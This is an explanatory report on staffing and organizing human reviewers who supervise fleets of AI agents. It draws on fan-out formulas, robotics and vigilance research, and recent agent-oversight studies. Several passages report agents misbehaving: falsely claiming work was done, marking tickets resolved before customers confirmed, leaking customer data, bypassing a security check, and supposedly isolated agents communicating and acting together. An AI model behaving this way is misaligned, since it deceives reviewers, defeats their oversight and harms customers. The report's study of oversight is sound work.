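# Organizing human teams that supervise fleets of AI agents

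## What it means to supervise a fleet of AI agents

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps and acts through tools such as code, web browsers or company databases. While a chatbot can explain a bill to a customer, an agent can also open the billing system and change the bill. Most agents today combine a large language model, which turns a plain-language goal into a plan, with software that carries the plan out. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a primer that draws on fieldwork in a biology laboratory, Passi and Singh (2026) stress that people who delegate to an agent hand over judgment as well as labour, because the agent decides how to do the job. The agent can misread the goal, make a bad plan for a goal it read correctly, or depart from a good plan.

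Companies now run fleets of AI agents, which are sets of agents running at the same time under the supervision of the same people. A reviewer is a person whose job is to watch, approve, correct or stop the agents. Reviewing a fleet differs from using an agent because the reviewer usually did not set the task, has many other agents to look after, and shares the work with colleagues. Somebody therefore has to decide how many reviewers there are, who looks at what, for how long, and who can stop an agent. Researchers who study robot operators met the same problem earlier. According to *Teams*, part of an online review of human–robot interaction, some of them concluded that designers should ask how many people it takes to manage a given number of robots efficiently, rather than how many robots one person can manage.

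### A company with 200 agents

A subscription company might have 200 agents that change customer accounts. Each agent takes a customer's message, looks up the account, works out what the customer wants and makes the change, which may be a new address, a refund, a cheaper plan or a closed account. The agents run day and night, and reviewers supervise them in shifts.

A reviewer's screen shows what each agent is working on, a queue of actions awaiting approval, and warnings about agents that have run unusually long or repeated the same step. The reviewer can open each entry to see the customer's message, the agent's summary of its work, and a log of every step. The reviewer decides whether the action fits the customer's request and the company's rules. They can then approve it, refuse it, write a correction, undo a change, pause the agent, or hand the case to a specialist.

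Supervising a fleet of AI agents involves two jobs. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in language-model applications, separates review, in which each output passes through a person, from monitoring, in which a person oversees the behaviour of the whole system. A supervisor clearing an approval queue is doing review, but noticing that refunds have doubled since noon takes monitoring, because the increase isn't visible in any single case.

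### Before, during and after the run

People can supervise an agent before it runs, while it runs, or after it finishes. Passi and Singh call these steering, real-time monitoring and post-hoc auditing.

Steering means setting limits and giving directions in advance. The subscription company might bar its agents from closing an account or refunding more than $100 without approval, and give them written rules on what counts as proof of identity. Each rule applies to all 200 agents, so steering takes little work, but somebody has to foresee the failure that the rule prevents.

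Real-time monitoring can catch a failure nobody foresaw before one wrong assumption spreads through twenty later steps. It is hard to do because the reviewer has to understand the work while the agent is still changing it.

Auditing removes the time pressure but not the volume of material to review. Passi and Singh describe a test of Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, on a one-sentence question about which two US presidents' birthplaces lie farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages to answer it, and the log was 7,230 words long, which takes about half an hour to read.

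Checking only the answer is much quicker, but it can miss the failure. In the laboratory that Passi and Singh observed, researchers asked an agent to calculate the average speed of each fruit fly in an experiment, and then to average across the flies. The agent used a single fly to represent the group. By luck, that fly moved at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted error and passed the automatic check. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong." An account agent could likewise refund the right sum for a reason that will produce the wrong sum in later cases.

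### Failures that users report

*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) found 6,623 agent failures, in 23 categories, in 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities between January 2025 and June 2026. It counted a failure when an agent handled a delegated task in a way its user did not expect. A language model sorted the posts, and the researchers tested it against their own labels on 95 posts.

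In about a tenth of these failures, the agent reported something it had not done. One agent reported that an update was complete, but the user discovered that it had left one of 15 files untouched. At the subscription company, an agent failing this way might tell a customer that a refund is on its way when no refund exists. In 1.9 percent of failures, the agent met a target but defeated its purpose. One team measured its agent by how fast it resolved support tickets, and the agent began marking tickets as resolved before customers had confirmed that anything was fixed. In another 2.5 percent, the agent leaked information, as when one gave a user the names and reservation times of real customers.

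Those percentages show what people post about, which is a poor guide to how often failures happen. When Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 experienced users, the ranking of failures on Reddit bore no relation to how many of the users had experienced each one. Each participant read scenarios from five categories and rated how serious the failure was and how easy it would be to notice. Across the 23 categories, failures rated more serious tended to be rated harder to notice (rank correlation −0.61). These ratings are expectations about written scenarios, from 14 to 17 people per category, and people who had experienced a failure thought it easier to notice than people who merely found it plausible. Still, the company would be unwise to assume that its screen draws attention to the most serious failures. The screen shows a long running time when an agent is stuck in a loop, but an agent that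 has bypassed a security check may just appear to have finished early.

### What developers do in practice

Software development is the best place to start for a close account of how people oversee agents at work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) draws on interviews of about an hour each with 17 developers in July and August 2025. Twelve worked at the same large technology company as the researchers. All used agents at least weekly for professional work, and most had seven or more years of programming experience.

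These developers put in much of their effort before the agent ran. They wrote standing instructions and lists of forbidden actions, drafted plans with the agent, and split large tasks into pieces small enough to test separately. They rarely watched an agent work, though a few glanced at the log or took an unusually long run as a sign of trouble. One found that correcting an agent after it had started making mistakes seldom worked, and preferred to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again.

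In the interviews, the developers talked mostly about checking finished work, where they took shortcuts such as skimming. Some judged the agent's plan and assumed the agent had followed it. Some took passing tests as proof of correct code. When the work was unfamiliar, they tended to trust the agent, and one released a feature in a programming language that the developer had not known a month earlier. Their care varied with the stakes. One developer read and approved every line that would go into a larger system, while another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as adaptations to more material than anyone could read, which seems fair, though the shortcuts can still let failures through.

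It is unclear how far this carries over to the 200 account agents. The developers gave their agents small tasks, which the researchers suspect is why live monitoring seemed unnecessary. But in a later and larger survey of 203 developers, conducted in August and September 2026, 57 percent reported watching agent output and stepping in when needed (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026, *From Delegation to Action Approval*). The samples differ too much to prove that habits changed, and both studies rely on self-reports.

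The survey also distinguishes reviewing what an agent produced from approving what it asks to do. Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61 percent often approved at least one type of action, such as running a command or reading a sensitive file, without looking closely. Among the other developers the figure was 67 percent, and the difference was not statistically significant. An account agent's work consists almost entirely of actions, so a company that hires people who review output carefully can't assume they will also check actions carefully before approving them.

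### How much evidence there is on teams

The developers in these studies mostly supervised agents that they themselves had assigned work to. Three searches of preprints posted since June 2025 and one news search found no study of a human team overseeing language-model agents, judging by titles and excerpts.

Some research comes close to studying human teams that supervise fleets of agents. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 developers who run several coding agents side by side. Most ran two to four at a time, far fewer than 200. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) studies a team of agents with one human member. Over three experiments, errors that the human caught in the agents' work made up 18, 8 and 18 percent of all corrections. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study of 36 people overseeing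 a coding agent. They felt confident but missed silent defects because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of a particular fault. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, only 21 percent of developers relied on another developer to review agent-written code.

*Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) reports that 74 percent of survey respondents relied on people to validate their agents' output. Hardly anyone has measured how to organize those people, so the evidence has to come from older kinds of work.

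### Three older bodies of research

Sociotechnical systems research began in British coal mines. IEEE's *Sociotechnical systems* recounts how Eric Trist and Ken Bamforth of the Tavistock Institute showed in 1951 that mechanized longwall mining had disrupted the small, self-managing teams that used to organize the work underground. Later researchers drew the principle of joint optimization from such cases. *Socio-Technical Theory* (Abbas and Michael, 2023) explains that a work system has a social part and a technical part, and succeeds when its designers optimize the two together. The opposite is to buy the technology and then fit people around it. If the subscription company buys a review screen that shows one case at a time, no roster will let a reviewer see that forty agents are making the same mistake.

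Control-room studies examine how people supervise machinery that mostly runs itself, in power stations, chemical plants, cockpits and air traffic centres. They cover alarms, attention, workload and shift handovers, and related work on robots and drones covers how many machines an operator can handle. The engineer Thomas Sheridan described the job as a loop of planning, teaching the machine, monitoring it, intervening and learning. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) applied this scheme to 19 developers, watching each one work with coding agents and then having each draw a diagram of the process. They expanded Sheridan's five stages to seven, with waiting and reviewing as separate stages. In the same field, Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that the more an automated system does, the more its operator's skill and grasp of the situation decay, so that the operator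 is least ready when needed. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply this warning to agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, but they are arguing a position, and the evidence they cite on agents is still early.

The reviewer's working day is most like a content moderator's. Online platforms employ moderators to judge posts against written rules. Moderators take cases from a queue, decide quickly, and pass the hard ones to a specialist. Research on moderation covers consistency between moderators, queue design and the strain of the work, and the subscription company will face all three in some form.

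### Where the comparison holds and where it breaks

In all these settings, as in an agent fleet, most of what reviewers see is fine, a little is seriously wrong, and a limited number of people must find it during long shifts. Results about human attention and about groups should carry over reasonably well, since the reviewers are still human, but results that depend on the machinery are more doubtful.

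The most obvious difference is speed. Long and colleagues cite measurements showing that coding agents produce 33.9 to 46.8 tokens (word fragments) a second, while an average adult reads about 5.3. If all 200 account agents wrote nonstop at these speeds, keeping up with them would take about 1,300 to 1,800 readers. Reviewers of a busy fleet therefore have to sample or filter the output, and the choice of what reaches them matters as much as how well they read it.

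People who supervise agents also review different material from control-room operators and content moderators. A control-room alarm signals that a pressure or temperature has crossed a limit. An agent produces language and code, including a fluent description of what it did, and the failures that Mittal and colleagues collected show that this description can be false. Moderators also read language, but they judge a finished post, while an agent's reviewer has to judge a chain of actions, some of which have already changed a customer's account.

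Agents can also share faults. Two hundred agents that run on one model with the same instructions may all misread an instruction in the same way at the same time, whereas 200 human clerks would misread it in different ways. This makes a single caught error more informative, because it is a reason to check the other 199 agents at once. One developer described to Dhanorkar and colleagues a habit of giving two agents the same task and trusting the result more when they agree. Shared faults make this check less reliable, because agreement is weak evidence if both agents are prone to the same mistake.

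Finally, reviewers can often pause an agent with little harm. An account agent can usually wait ten minutes, though the customer has to wait too, whereas a pilot cannot halt an aircraft in the air and a plant operator who shuts down on a suspicion may lose a day's output. Some pauses are riskier, such as when an agent has cancelled the old plan and not yet started the new one, so the reviewer has to know what the agent has done to pause it at the right moment. But where a pause causes only a short delay, the company can let its reviewers act on much weaker evidence than a power station could accept.

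## How many agents one person can supervise

The subscription company has 200 account agents and has to decide how many reviewers to put on duty. In the early 2000s, roboticists worked out a formula for fan-out, the number of robots one person can supervise at acceptable performance. The term also applies to AI agents. The formula is easy to use because it needs only two durations, but that simplicity also makes it easy to trust too much.

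### The formula

Neglect time is how long an agent can run without human attention before its work falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long a person needs to bring the agent back to that level, including working out what it has done.

Imagine that a reviewer has just finished with one agent and turns to the others. The agent will need attention again after one neglect time. Each of the other agents takes up one interaction time, so the reviewer can get through as many of them as there are interaction times in a neglect time. Counting the original agent as well gives

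FO = 1 + NT/IT

where FO is fan-out, NT is neglect time and IT is interaction time. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, present this as an upper limit for robots that are identical and independent. By independent they mean that no robot can do another's job and no robot's performance depends on another's.

Suppose an account agent runs for 27 minutes before it needs a check, and the check takes 3 minutes. Fan-out is 1 + 27/3 = 10, so 200 agents need 20 reviewers. Now suppose the reviewer also needs 2 minutes to switch from one case to the next. Interaction time becomes 5 minutes, fan-out falls to 1 + 27/5 = 6.4, and the company needs 32 reviewers, 12 more than before. If each reviewer has a fixed set of agents, the company needs 34, because each reviewer can take only 6. These figures count the reviewers on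 duty at any one time. Since the agents run day and night, the company will have to employ several times as many.

Fan-out depends only on the ratio of neglect time to interaction time. Halving interaction time from 5 minutes to 2.5 raises fan-out to 11.8, and so does doubling neglect time from 27 minutes to 54. A better review screen can therefore raise fan-out as much as a better agent can.

Neglect time also depends on what level of performance the company considers acceptable. Crandall and colleagues point out that a stricter standard shortens it, because the robot's performance falls to the minimum sooner. A manager who says each reviewer can handle ten agents is therefore also setting a standard for the work, perhaps without realizing it.

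For a mixed fleet, Crandall and colleagues replace the formula with a test: each agent's neglect time must be at least as long as the interaction times of all the other agents added together. Ten ordinary account agents pass, since checking the other nine for 3 minutes each takes 27 minutes, which is exactly each agent's neglect time. If one agent handles account closures and has a neglect time of only 15 minutes, only five ordinary agents can accompany it, for a team of six. A reviewer who checks the closure agent twice in each round can supervise eight ordinary agents alongside it, but has to keep to a strict timetable.

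### How researchers measured the two times

Much of an operator's interaction with a robot is thinking, which is hard to time, so Olsen and Wood (2004), in *Fan-out*, estimated interaction time from other measurements. They asked people to find targets in a simulated maze with 18 robots, more than anyone could keep busy, and took the average number of active robots as the fan-out. They also measured activity time, which runs from a command until the robot stops making progress or receives another command. They divided activity time by fan-out to get the estimate.

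The researchers first tried to measure neglect time directly, by putting robots at random places in the maze and timing how long they ran before getting stuck. These times were much longer than users left robots alone in practice. Users saw trouble coming and redirected robots early, or gave them short tasks because they didn't trust them with long ones. A company that times how long its agents run before they stop for help will probably overestimate neglect time in the same way.

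Activity time also changes the formula slightly. If a robot keeps working while the operator deals with it, as a car does while someone steers, fan-out is 1 + NT/IT. If it stands idle during the interaction, fan-out is NT/IT. For account agents that pause during review, fan-out is nine instead of ten, because on average one of the reviewer's ten agents is paused.

In the main experiment, eight people raced each other for prize money, because some earlier participants had collected their pay without trying hard. Average fan-out was 1.46 with a robot that stopped at every obstacle, 2.94 with one that bounced off obstacles, and 5.11 with one that planned a path around them. In mazes with fewer obstacles, the planning robot reached 9.09. Estimated interaction time hardly differed between robots, as the formula predicts when the controls are the same. A smaller display that forced people to scroll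 cut the planning robot's fan-out from 5.11 to 3.97. Fan-out varied this much within one maze simulation, so the subscription company can't use a ratio from another industry to decide how many reviewers to hire.

Olsen and Wood also varied the robots' speed. When they tripled the speed of the simplest robot, fan-out fell from 2.54 to 0.89 because the robot ran into obstacles sooner. A faster account agent could have the same effect. If it works twice as fast but makes the same number of mistakes per case, its neglect time falls from 27 minutes to 13.5, and each reviewer can supervise 5.5 agents instead of ten. Each reviewer still supervises about the same amount of work.

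Crandall and colleagues measured how a robot's performance declines while its operator neglects it. Forty students with no experience of the robots drove them through simulated mazes in 120 ten-minute sessions. When a student finished with a robot, the software locked it for a random period, during which the student drove a second robot or did arithmetic. This showed how far the neglected robot's performance had fallen and how long the student took to restore it. After 30 seconds of neglect, a robot following a list of waypoints was still working at about 40 percent of capacity. Robots that students steered by joystick or directed one junction at a time were at or near zero.

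The next experiment tested whether such measurements predict how a team performs. Thirteen people supplied the times, and 24 others each managed three robots. The predicted completion times were close to the actual ones in simple mazes. In complex mazes with the less autonomous robots, people finished sooner than predicted. They had parked robots in different regions and ignored any that had no target nearby, which worked because any robot could collect any target. Someone reviewing account agents can't ignore some of them in this way, because each agent has its own customer.

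### Waiting

The formula assumes that agents need attention one at a time, in rotation. With ten agents, the reviewer is then always busy and no agent waits. If running and review times instead vary randomly around 27 and 3 minutes, following the exponential distribution common in queueing theory, an agent in a team of ten waits an average of about 6 minutes for its reviewer, even though the reviewer is idle a sixth of the time. With five agents per reviewer, the average wait drops to about a minute and a half, but the company needs 40 reviewers instead of 20. A queue shared between reviewers would shorten the wait at less cost.

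*Developing Performance Metrics for the Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (Crandall and Cummings, 2007) describes an experiment in which waiting grew quickly. Twelve people directed teams of two, four, six and eight simulated robots, which had eight minutes to bring objects out of a maze. To pick up an object, the operator had to find a city on a map, which stood in for identifying something in a video image. The score was the number of objects collected minus the number of robots still inside when time ran out.

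| Robots in team | Interaction time (s) | Neglect time (s) | Waiting time (s) | Share of cycle spent waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.2 | 22.3 | 8.7 | 18% |
| 4 | 16.9 | 36.6 | 26.9 | 33% |
| 6 | 15.8 | 44.7 | 45.0 | 43% |
| 8 | 15.7 | 52.2 | 67.6 | 50% |

The best teams had four to six robots. Teams of six and eight collected more objects than smaller teams, but they also left more robots behind. A company that counts only the cases its AI agents close would choose the larger team, and might not notice how many cases had gone wrong.

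The formula did a poor job of finding the best team size. It gave less than 2.5 when Crandall and Cummings used times from the two-robot teams and 4.3 when they used times from the eight-robot teams, because measured neglect time rose with team size. Operators with two robots often returned to one before it had finished its errand, so the researchers could not measure how long it could have run alone. A version of the formula that adds waiting time to interaction time gave steadier answers, but they were all below two, far fewer robots than people could manage. The subscription company would do better to try several team sizes and measure the failures at each than to compute one number from a pilot.

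### Uneven failures, lost awareness and dependence

Neglect time is an average, so it can be misleading. If half the account agents go wrong after 7 minutes and half after 47, the average is still 27. A reviewer who returns after 27 minutes will find that half the agents have been doing bad work for 20 minutes.

It can also be hard to tell when an agent's neglect time ends. Olsen and Wood's robots stopped moving when they were stuck, so a computer could record the moment, though the researchers expected this to be harder with more intelligent robots. An account agent that has misread the refund policy keeps issuing refunds. To estimate its neglect time, somebody has to check completed cases and work out when the errors began.

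Interaction time isn't fixed either. Olsen and Wood divide it into choosing which robot needs attention, catching up on that robot's situation, deciding what to do, and giving the command. They expected choosing and catching up to take longer as the number of robots grows, so each added robot would increase the time needed to supervise the others. Their speed tests partly supported this. In Crandall and Cummings's experiment, though, interaction time fell slightly when there were more robots. People may have become more efficient under pressure, or they may have given each robot less thought. If a company's average review time falls after it adds agents, the company can't tell from the average which of these has happened.

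Catching up is also much harder with an AI agent than with a dot on a map. In Crandall and Cummings's experiment, switching between robots took about 1.7 seconds. Passi and Singh describe an agents' log that takes half an hour to read. If each check on an account agent required reading a log that long, fan-out would be 1.9. To reach a fan-out of ten, the reviewer has to judge the case from a summary, so the judgment depends heavily on whether the summary is true.

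Finally, agents may depend on one another. For example, one agent may update an address that another uses to send a replacement card. A mistake by the first agent then causes both to fail, and pausing the first delays the second. An operator may not know that the agents are connected. In July 2026, supposedly isolated agents at OpenAI communicated with one another and acted together. When agents interact, the reviewer also has to watch what passes between them, which the formula doesn't account for.

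### Higher ratios in hospitals, taxis and military swarms

People outside robotics laboratories often supervise many more than ten things at once. Hospital telemetry technicians monitor the heart rhythms of dozens of patients, usually from another room. In *Patient Load Effects on Response Time to Critical Arrhythmias in Cardiac Telemetry*, Segall, Hobbs and colleagues (2015) randomly assigned technicians to loads of between 16 and 48 patients and timed their responses to a simulated cardiac arrest. The technicians responded more slowly at the heaviest load. This evidence is unusually direct because the loads were assigned at random and the researchers knew exactly when the emergency began. It applies best to alerts that a reviewer can recognize at a glance, as a technician recognizes a dangerous rhythm. It applies less well to a wrongful refund, which looks much like a proper one until somebody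 reads the case.

Driverless taxis have an even higher ratio. Waymo told a US senator in February 2026 that it had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43. The assistants respond when a car requests guidance, and the car continues to drive itself. This ratio works only if the car detects when it needs help. The figure also reflects one company's staffing and doesn't show how performance would change with more or fewer assistants.

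The highest ratio comes from a trial by DARPA, the US military's research agency. In the final exercise of its OFFSET programme in 2021, one commander supervised a swarm of more than 100 ground and air robots at an urban training site. Adams, Hamell and Walker, in *Can a Single Human Supervise a Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, estimated the commander's workload from body sensors. The workload often rose above their threshold for overload, but only for a few minutes at a time, and the commander completed the missions.

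The commander gave orders to groups of robots rather than checking all 100 one by one. A single order could send a group to surround a building, and software worked out what each robot should do. The nearest equivalent at the subscription company is changing a rule for all 200 agents at once, which one person can easily do. Checking whether each agent has followed the rule is a different job. The trial measured the commander's workload and whether the mission succeeded, so it gives little idea of how many misbehaving robots a commander would notice.

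### What is known for AI agents

The most detailed figures on people supervising AI agents come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, interactive agents there were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Among research staff the ratio was 19 to one, according to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (Junghwan Park, 2026), a Korean summary of the study.

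The six-to-one ratio measures how much agent work there is per person. It is not a fan-out, because it doesn't measure how much of that work a person could supervise well. According to the summary, the study counted sessions that employees had started themselves, added the hours of any helper agents running in parallel, and assumed that every employee worked 40 hours a week. An engineer whose one session launches five helpers may not look at any of them.

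Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that about 80 percent of the elapsed time in Claude sessions was spent waiting for a person. Robots in Crandall and Cummings's eight-robot teams waited half the time, and those teams were already too large. But an idle coding agent may cost very little. Hochstein (2026) points out in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. At the subscription company, idle time matters when a customer is also waiting.

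Some staff cannot read everything their agents produce. Hochstein gives the study's estimates of how long an employee would need to read a week of their agents' output: 12 hours in marketing and communications, 26 in legal and policy, 43 in finance and accounting, and 424 in engineering and research. The last figure is more than the 168 hours in a week, and each engineer would need more than ten full-time readers working 40 hours a week. The estimates assume a reading speed of 250 words a minute and three words for every four tokens, and they include no time to think about the text or check it.

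People who can read only part of the output need to know which part matters. An engineer quoted by Hochstein complained that agents are bad at signalling this, comparing them to children who sound as alarmed when they want a juice box opened as when they have a bleeding finger. In Olsen and Wood's terms, the agents make it slow to choose where to look next. A queue loses most of its benefit if the reviewer has to open every request to find the urgent one.

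Employees responded by doing more of what the study calls meta-work, such as writing instructions for agents, planning and reviewing their work, and building dashboards to monitor them. Meta-work's share of interactive sessions rose from 10 to 22 percent in a year. In the infrastructure group, it made up 29 percent. The study didn't measure time. An automatic classifier sorted a sample of 2,000 one-line chat summaries, and short chats counted as much as long ones, so Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) is wrong to give the 22 percent as a share of employees' time. The rise still suggests that agents create supervision work that a staffing plan based on review time alone would miss.

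To check whether quality had fallen, the study compared code written by agents with code that the same person had written by hand, in the same month and the same part of the codebase. It found no difference in how often people later deleted or reversed the two kinds of code. This is reassuring, but those figures include a failure only if somebody noticed it. The study doesn't report how often employees catch their agents' mistakes, which a company would need to know to set a safe ratio of agents to supervisors.

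There are other reasons for caution. Anthropic sells the agents, published no raw data, and tripled in size within a year. Its staff chose when to start using agents, so the people who run the most agents may differ from the rest. Bot Mutiny relays a *Guardian* report in which outside researchers questioned the study's motives and framing, with a stock market listing expected soon. Anthropic's employees also mostly supervise their own agents on tasks they set themselves. A reviewer at the subscription company starts each case without the knowledge that comes from setting the task, which probably makes interaction time longer.

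Better records of what an agent did might shorten interaction time. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, a February 2026 study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, tested how people find errors in the records of an agent that operates a computer. A redesigned display helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but their final judgments were not meaningfully more accurate. Under the formula, the new display raises fan-out because it reduces interaction time. But if reviewers were already missing serious errors, a company that assigned each of them more agents would have them missing errors across more agents.

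### Whether people can supervise large swarms at all

Some researchers doubt that people can supervise large swarms of AI agents in any useful sense. The simplest argument rests on the reading figures. If an engineer can't read even a tenth of what the agents produce, most of the work goes out unseen, no matter who is officially responsible for it. The loss of skill that Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi warn about would weaken supervision further.

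The usual reply is that people don't need to see most of the agents' work, because software can check it and pass on only the doubtful cases. Each agent can then run much longer between human checks. Staff at Anthropic already do some of this. Hochstein mentions an agent that sorts requests from other agents, and agents that review one another's output.

A filter that clears checks without a person can greatly reduce the number of reviewers needed. Suppose one at the subscription company clears nine out of ten checks. Each agent then needs a reviewer about every 270 minutes instead of every 27. With 3-minute reviews, fan-out rises from 10 to 91, so three reviewers can cover all 200 agents.

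That calculation assumes that the remaining cases are no harder than the old ones, but they are almost certainly harder, because the filter has removed the easy cases. If each takes 15 minutes, fan-out is 19 and the company needs 11 reviewers. This is still far fewer than 20, so filtering remains worthwhile.

The argument also assumes that the filter catches the failures, which is less well supported. Neglect time is how long an agent's work stays acceptable, and a filter extends it only for failures it detects. Suppose an agent starts going wrong after 27 minutes in a way that the filter can't recognize. The agent may do bad work for about four hours before a reviewer happens to see it, whereas without the filter a reviewer would have looked straight away.

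Even a fairly good filter can miss many serious failures. The 200 agents need about 400 checks an hour. If one check in 100 involves a serious failure and the filter misses a fifth of those, it will miss nearly 20 a day. A reviewer might have missed some of them too, so the filter could still be the better choice. The company can't know without measuring how many failures the filter and the reviewer each miss.

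A filter that runs on the same language model as the agents may also share their faults, and approve the same wrong refund 200 times. If it relies on the agents' own summaries, it will accept false ones. A program that compares each reported refund with the payment records uses independent evidence and doesn't share the model's misunderstandings. It can catch a refund that never happened, but it can't determine whether the customer deserved one.

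The dispute is largely about how often filters miss serious failures and how much damage those failures cause, and companies have published little about either. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI developers report how well they oversee their agents' actions and how much of their research the agents perform. For the subscription company, the most useful figure would be the share of serious failures that both the filter and the reviewers miss, measured at several ratios of agents to people.

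## Why attention declines and rare failures are missed

The subscription company's reviewers will miss some failures, however few agents each one supervises. Psychologists have studied two of the reasons. People detect less the longer they watch, and even when fresh, they miss a larger share of rare events than of common ones. These problems call for different remedies, so a company needs to know which one it has.

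### The clock test

In 1943, the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth why trained radar operators were missing German submarines. The operators watched for faint blips during long flights over the Bay of Biscay, and missed more of them as each flight went on. Mackworth built a simpler version of the job, a two-hour test in which observers watched a pointer move around a blank white face like the hand of a clock and reported its occasional double jumps.

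*Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review of research relevant to tank crews, reports that accuracy fell by about 10 percent in the first half hour and then more slowly. Psychologists call this decline in detecting rare events the vigilance decrement. Across many later tasks, the decline was complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15. These are group averages, and according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (2025), individuals rarely follow the average curve. The company therefore can't use the averages to predict when a particular reviewer will start missing failures.

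Mackworth also looked for ways to prevent the decline. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reports that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or removed it. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect, so telling reviewers to stay alert probably won't help much.

### Sensitivity and response criterion

A reviewer who catches fewer bad cases may have become worse at telling them from good ones (lower sensitivity, in signal detection theory), or may be demanding more evidence before raising an alarm (a stricter response criterion).

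Suppose a reviewer gives every account change a suspicion score. Harmless changes average 0 and harmful ones average 2, and the scores for each kind follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations, so here it is 2. The criterion is the score above which the reviewer raises an alarm, in this case 1.

An hour later, the reviewer is catching 69 percent of harmful changes instead of 84 percent. Either of two changes could explain this:

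| | Criterion | d′ | Harmful changes caught | Harmless changes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of shift | 1.0 | 2.0 | 84% | 16% |
| Stricter criterion | 1.5 | 2.0 | 69% | 7% |
| Lower sensitivity | 1.0 | 1.5 | 69% | 16% |

The catch rate is the same in both cases, but false alarms fall only if the criterion has become stricter. In practice nobody can see the suspicion scores, so researchers work backwards from the two rates:

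d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here H is the share of harmful cases caught, F is the share of harmless cases flagged, and z converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve. A company that records only the failures its reviewers catch can't do this calculation, so it can't tell whether to change what it rewards, which may loosen a strict criterion, or make harmful cases easier to recognize.

### What changes during a watch

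In 1979, Raja Parasuraman tested when each of these changes occurs. Participants listened to sounds for three 15-minute blocks, at either 15 or 30 sounds a minute. Some listened for a tone hidden in a burst of noise, which they could judge from that sound alone. Others heard a tone every time and had to notice when it was slightly louder than usual, which required them to remember the usual loudness. After each sound, participants rated how confident they were that it was a target.

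Detections and false alarms both fell in all four conditions, which suggests that people became more reluctant to report a signal. Sensitivity fell only when people had to compare sounds with a remembered standard at the faster rate. A reviewer who checks refunds against a rule held in memory is making a similar comparison, so showing the rule beside the refund may help. The analogy is loose, though. A scrolling log of 200 agents could easily exceed 30 events a minute, but a reviewer who spends 3 minutes on each case works far more slowly.

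See and colleagues later found that sensitivity falls more widely than Parasuraman's result suggested. Their 1995 meta-analysis covered 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies published between 1980 and 1992, and sensitivity declined in the great majority of those conditions. They divided each fall in sensitivity by the experiment's error variation to put the results on a common scale. The average fall was 0.73 and the median 0.55. The size of the fall depended on a combination of the type of comparison, the speed of events, and whether people judged physical properties such as loudness or symbols such as digits.

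Thomson and colleagues argued in 2016 that much of this apparent loss of sensitivity is a measurement error. People in vigilance experiments often raise almost no false alarms. If they become stricter about what they report, they detect fewer targets but their false alarms can barely decrease, so the formula gives a lower sensitivity. To test this, the researchers asked people to pick out words for four-legged animals, and gave some of them occasional words for other animals as lures. When the researchers analysed only the targets and lures, people had become stricter but no less sensitive.

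Klein and Feltmate accept that this error can occur but think it is unwarranted to reject sensitivity loss entirely, partly because Thomson and colleagues left out much of the earlier research. A third possibility is that people stop looking for a while. In 2021, McCarley and Yamani found evidence of lower sensitivity, a stricter criterion and more of these lapses. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* cites later analyses that used their method and clearly supported only the stricter criterion and the lapses. The shift to a stricter criterion is therefore the safest finding to apply to reviewers.

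### Why attention declines

One explanation for declining attention is that watching is hard work and uses up a limited supply of mental resources. Several experiments support this, finding steeper declines on more demanding tasks, and lack of sleep also seems to make the decline worse. But the theory is vague about what the resource is. Some researchers have proposed that it is glucose in the brain, without yet showing that a shortage of it causes the decline.

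Underload theories, by contrast, attribute the decline in attention to boredom. When watching is dull, people begin to respond mechanically or their minds wander. They report more unrelated thoughts as a task goes on, and some do better when the task is more varied or they have a second task to do alongside it. If these theories are right, giving a bored reviewer even fewer cases could worsen their attention.

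Some researchers combine the two explanations because there is evidence for both. One proposal is that a person's mental resources stay constant but their control over them weakens, so more go to unrelated thoughts. Another is that people keep weighing the task against other things they could be doing. Luna and colleagues found that attention declined at low and high mental load but not at moderate load, though a later experiment did not always reproduce this. A company can't yet look up the right load for an agent reviewer, but it can reject the assumption that less work always improves attention.

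A simpler explanation is that people learn how rare the targets are. They expect too many at first and raise fewer alarms as they discover the true rate. Craig found strong support for this in a 1978 reanalysis of 30 published studies. This explanation accounts for the stricter criterion without assuming exhaustion, and it implies that even a well-rested reviewer will be strict if they know how rare harm is.

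### Laboratory and workplace

Peter Hancock has argued that laboratories largely create the vigilance decrement by forcing people to watch a dull display they would never choose to watch. Someone in a real control room can usually talk to a colleague or do another task. In response, *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* notes that drivers of automated cars also become worse at detecting critical events, even in realistic and dangerous conditions. Both points can be true, because the decline may be real but smaller than laboratory results suggest.

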